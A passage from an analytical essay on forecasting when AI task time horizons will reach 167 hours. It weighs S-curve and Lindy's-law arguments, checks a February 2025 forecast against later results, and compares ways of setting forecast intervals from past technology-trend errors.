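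The borrowed width is large enough to cover a slowdown of this kind. If growth in the task time horizon fell tomorrow to half its 2019–2025 rate and stayed there for five years, the log error would be about −3.1, meaning the forecast would be too high by a factor of 21. For a series with the 2019–2025 drift and six past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula with θ = 0.63 gives a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the error would be within one standard deviation.

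But a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should also move the central date later, because the expected error is all in one direction. Whether to expect a slowdown is a separate question. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck for better algorithms, which rules out rapid progress from AI systems improving software without more compute. Their forecast also depends on one company's spending plans, which can change within a year.

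### AI systems speeding up AI research

Progress could instead speed up if AI systems did much of the work of AI research. Kwa and colleagues think substantial automation is likely once task time horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the time needed to get from there to one-month horizons. The 53 technologies include only weak versions of this feedback. Better computers helped engineers design the next generation of chips, for example, but cheaper beer and aluminium did little to help researchers reduce their costs further.

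Shrinking doubling times have a limited effect on the date of a nearby target. At a constant doubling time, the wait from 12 to 167 hours is 498 days. It falls to about 431 days if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and to about 323 days if each takes 30% less. The target date then comes two to six months sooner, which is still within the borrowed range, since that range starts six months after February 2026.

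Acceleration can shorten the wait by at most its full length, while a slowdown can add years to it. Both effects can be larger when the target is farther away. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a task time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month. At a doubling time of 218 days, the wait is 4.8 years. Twice that doubling time would add 4.8 years, whereas half the starting level would add only 0.6 years.

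Since 2024, companies have trained models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. This may have raised the growth rate permanently, or it may have been a one-time gain, in which case growth will slow again. Kwa and colleagues discuss both possibilities and think that training of this kind is more likely to speed up the trend than slow it.

So the past forecast errors are probably large enough to cover any one of these changes over the next few years. But they are a poor guide to how likely each change is, especially since the set of 53 technologies excludes products whose costs had stopped falling.

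### The argument that progress is levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

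That comparison favours the S-curve because, as they acknowledge, they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential to minimise errors in logarithms. If the estimate for GPT-2 (two seconds) is wrong by a factor of 100, the error is only about three minutes. The fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and provides little evidence about whether growth was exponential over the six years.

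An S-curve of this kind reaches half of its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a task time horizon of about 110 minutes, so if the curve's inflection point was in June 2025, at about two hours, its ceiling would be about four hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, and the lower end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling.

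Ge and colleagues also fitted a more detailed model, in which a system's capability is the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. The fit put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and forecast the one for reasoning in June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves can look exponential for a long time, because a new technology takes over as an old one flattens. Growth then ends unless another breakthrough arrives. This is a plausible account of exponential trends in general, and the failure of one curve doesn't refute it. But the model's forecast agreed with METR's older exponential until about July 2026, so a reading of 12 hours in February was far above both.

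They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are and didn't intend to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The 12-hour reading supports their point about fragility, although the exponential forecast was too low.

### Using the age of the trend

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that everyone knows exponentials must end, but that this doesn't tell anyone when. Alexander points out that the next model released broke the S-curve forecast, and that older United Nations projections of falling birth rates and official projections of solar deployment also predicted a levelling-off too early.

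For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. AI progress since 2019 would get about seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. Both figures come from one formula. If a trend has lasted a years, then

chance that it lasts at least x more years = a / (a + x)

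With a = 7 and x = 2, the chance is 7/9, or 78%. The seven years are the median rather than the average, because the average of this distribution is infinite.

The formula assumes that the forecaster has come across the trend at a random point in its life. Its answer also depends heavily on the starting date. The trend date in the table is June 2027, about 1.4 years after February 2026.

| When the trend began | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change by the trend date | Chance of a change within five years |
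|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, the earliest start Alexander considers | 9 years | 13% | 36% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 16% | 42% |
| 2024, when growth may have sped up | 2 years | 40% | 71% |

The faster recent growth rate comes from a trend that is only two or three years old, so it would be inconsistent to extrapolate the slope since 2024 while assuming the reliability of the longer trend since 2019. The third row is therefore probably the better guide to whether a doubling time of 131 days will last, and the second row to whether rapid progress of some kind will continue.

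These percentages cover any change in the trend, including a speed-up, so they are not the chances of a plateau. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, too, a short record limits how far ahead a forecaster can trust the trend. The replayed forecasts also show how large the resulting errors are, which Lindy's law can't do.

### A forecast from February 2025

The AI record allows at least one check. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's January 2026 figures give it a task time horizon of 60 minutes. A forecaster using the long-run doubling time of 207 days would have expected about 190 minutes by early February 2026, 346 days later. Claude Opus 4.6 then had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, or 720 minutes. That is 3.8 times the forecast, a log error of +1.33.

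In terms of dates, the trend would have reached 12 hours in March 2027. It happened about 13 months earlier.

Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a forecast range of about 160 to 250 minutes. On a log scale, the outcome was nearly five times as far from the central forecast as the top of that range was, so uncertainty about the slope was a very poor guide to the size of the error.

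The borrowed widths did better. A doubling time of 207 days is a drift of 1.22 a year in natural log units, and the record since 2019 gives about six yearly changes. The table shows the forecast error divided by the standard deviation from Farmer and Lafond's formula. At this short range, θ has almost no effect on that standard deviation.

| Source of the volatility | Volatility | Standard deviation of the log error | Miss in standard deviations | Chance of a miss at least this large |
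|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.59 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 3% |
| Fitted relation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 18% |
| DNA sequencing | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.0 | 30% |

Under the fitted relation, a miss this large should happen between one time in five and one time in six. The 95% interval ran from 27 minutes to 22 hours, and the outcome fell well inside it. Any method with a standard deviation above 0.68 would have passed the same test, so the result only weakly supports this width. The outcome is about 2.6 times as likely under the fitted relation as under the transistor ratio, but almost equally likely under the DNA sequencing ratio.

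The interval also comes from a fitted relation that gives a 12% chance that the longest task time horizon ends below where it started, which is impossible because a record can't fall. Random walks usually have this flaw when used to forecast records.

Several choices affect the size of the miss. The interval for Opus 4.6's task time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the miss is between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations under the fitted relation. A forecast starting from o3 in April 2025, at 110 minutes on METR's earlier tasks, is about 295 minutes and misses by a factor of 2.4. A forecast using the 143-day doubling time of the 2024 models, which was available in 2025, is about 320 minutes and misses by a factor of 2.2. All of these forecasts were too low.

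A forecaster could respond by switching to the faster trend, which the June 2027 date is based on. That corrects the centre of the interval for a past error, but it doesn't show that the next error will be small. The record on energy projections is a reason not to assume that the next error will be in the same direction.

### How AI forecasters set the width now

Kwa and colleagues' range reflects only uncertainty about the fitted line. They give its late end inconsistently, as mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another. They say that large uncertainty may be appropriate in a long-term forecast, but they discuss its causes without giving its size.

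Whitfill and colleagues compare two paths, one with and one without a compute slowdown, and put no interval around either. The comparison shows how much that one assumption matters, but not how likely each path is. It would also be a mistake to read the two paths as limits on what could happen, as some energy planners did with the EIA's scenarios.

Other forecasters simulate the causes of progress. The AI Futures Timeline Model, which Astral Codex Ten recommends to sceptics, includes growth in compute, the number of researchers and the help that AI systems give them. Its developers run many simulations with different values for these inputs, so the width of the forecast reflects how unsure they are about each one. Some values come from data and others are guesses, and the developers then adjust the results by judgement.

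A simulation of this kind can represent causes that a random walk can't, such as compute growth that slows after 2028. Its weakness is that its dates depend on how the model is structured. Between April and December 2025, the developers' median date for full automation of coding moved later by about three to five years. They attribute this shift more to changes in the model than to new evidence about AI. One developer also found that replacing faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth moved the date by five years. The forecasts from Draper's ten models of the oil price also depended on model structure.

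None of these widths comes from the misses of earlier forecasts, and few such misses are available. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. This report from the research organisation RAND is a minor source, since language models did most of the drafting under human direction, but the point is hard to dispute. An AI forecast for 2030 can't be scored yet, and forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the same few models.

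### Four ways to use the past errors

A forecaster can use the width derived from past extrapolation errors as the whole interval, as a minimum, as one part of a mixture, or not at all. The ranges below are in years from February 2026 until AI reaches a task time horizon of 167 hours.

| Use | What the forecaster has to believe | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sole width | AI errors are about as large as the fitted relation implies | 0.5 to 3.4 years |
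| Minimum width | AI is no easier to forecast than transistors were | At least 0.7 to 2.5 years |
| One part of a mixture | The past errors are right unless something unusual happens, and someone can say how likely that is | 0.5 to 5.2 years, with a 5% chance that progress stops |
| None | The technologies are too different to be informative | No range from past errors |

Using the borrowed width alone prevents anyone from quietly narrowing it, but it requires extending the fitted relation well beyond its data. It also leaves out what is known about AI, such as companies' spending plans.

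Treating this width as a minimum requires only the weaker belief that forecasters need strong evidence to go narrower than past technologies suggest, though they may go wider. Knowing what drives a trend may not be strong enough evidence, since the EIA had a detailed model of the energy system and its errors still grew at about the pace of a random walk. AI may therefore be no more predictable than older technologies, even if compute drives it and companies order compute years ahead. The February 2025 forecast missed by 2.2 standard deviations when measured with the transistor volatility, so even this minimum may be too low.

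A random walk with positive drift makes a plateau very unlikely, so the natural way to include one is with a mixture. A forecaster could put some probability on progress stopping before 167 hours and spread the rest according to the borrowed distribution.

| Chance that progress stops first | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
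| 5% | 0.5 years | 1.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 20% | 0.5 years | 1.4 years | None, because the chance of never arriving exceeds 10% |

Allowing a 5% chance of a stop moves the late end from mid-2029 to spring 2031 but hardly affects the median. The late end of any AI interval therefore depends mostly on a probability that nobody has measured. Past technologies help a little in estimating it, but the filter removed several of the most useful cases. The replayed errors also already include trends that slowed, so adding a chance of a stop involves some double counting.

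Rejecting past errors altogether makes sense if the target is not a point on a measured trend. "Human-level AI" has no agreed level on any chart, so a forecaster cannot measure the remaining distance and calculate a date from it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use such forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, not as estimates to optimise around. For a target such as 167 hours, though, a forecaster who rejects past errors is left with the slope-only range or judgement. The slope-only range failed badly within a year, and in energy forecasting, experts' ranges contained the outcome less often than models' ranges did.

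The minimum is the most defensible choice for milestones one to three years away. Beyond that, a forecaster should use a mixture and publish the weights, because a lasting change in the trend becomes too likely to model with a random walk alone.

### When the measure reaches the target but the milestone has not arrived

All of these ranges are for the date when a measurement reaches 167 hours. Most people who ask about the milestone want to know when AI systems will be able to do a month of real software work, and that date may fall outside a range even if the measurement reaches 167 hours within it.

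Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a resource that runs out. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered success rates by about eight percentage points. Success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness delays a milestone without changing the trend, though no task was as messy as they estimate writing a good research paper to be.

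On a handful of issues from their own software, they also found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI systems' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held for long projects, a system with a task time horizon of 167 contractor hours could do only tasks that take a maintainer nine to 33 hours. Closing that gap would take 10 to 18 months at the recent pace. The ratio probably shrinks on longer projects, because a contractor has time to learn the code.

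Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another nine to 11 months. With both adjustments, the trend date moves from June 2027 to somewhere in 2029. Neither adjustment is a forecast error in Farmer and Lafond's sense. Widening the interval around June 2027 would be the wrong way to allow for them, because it would also add probability to dates before 2027.

Errors in the other direction would make the measured task time horizon too low, and the real milestone could then come before the measured one. Kwa and colleagues set each task's length from the people who succeeded, who tend to be faster, so the longest tasks may be longer than labeled. They also spent limited effort on getting the best performance out of each model.

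Outside software, the measure may not mark a milestone. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video-understanding tasks, in which human time was only weakly related to AI success, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of jobs. A forecaster could still extend a trend in those fields and apply the error of past extrapolations to it, but the resulting date would mean little.

This is clearest when reported as two probabilities. The fitted relation, with error in the drift included, gave about a 75% chance, as of February 2026, of a 167-hour reading by the end of 2027. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that such a system could do month-long projects at a real company, the chance of reaching the milestone that way by the end of 2027 is 45%, plus any chance that the ability arrives before the measurement shows it. Data on past technologies can help estimate the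 75%, but the 60% has to come from studies of AI systems doing real work.
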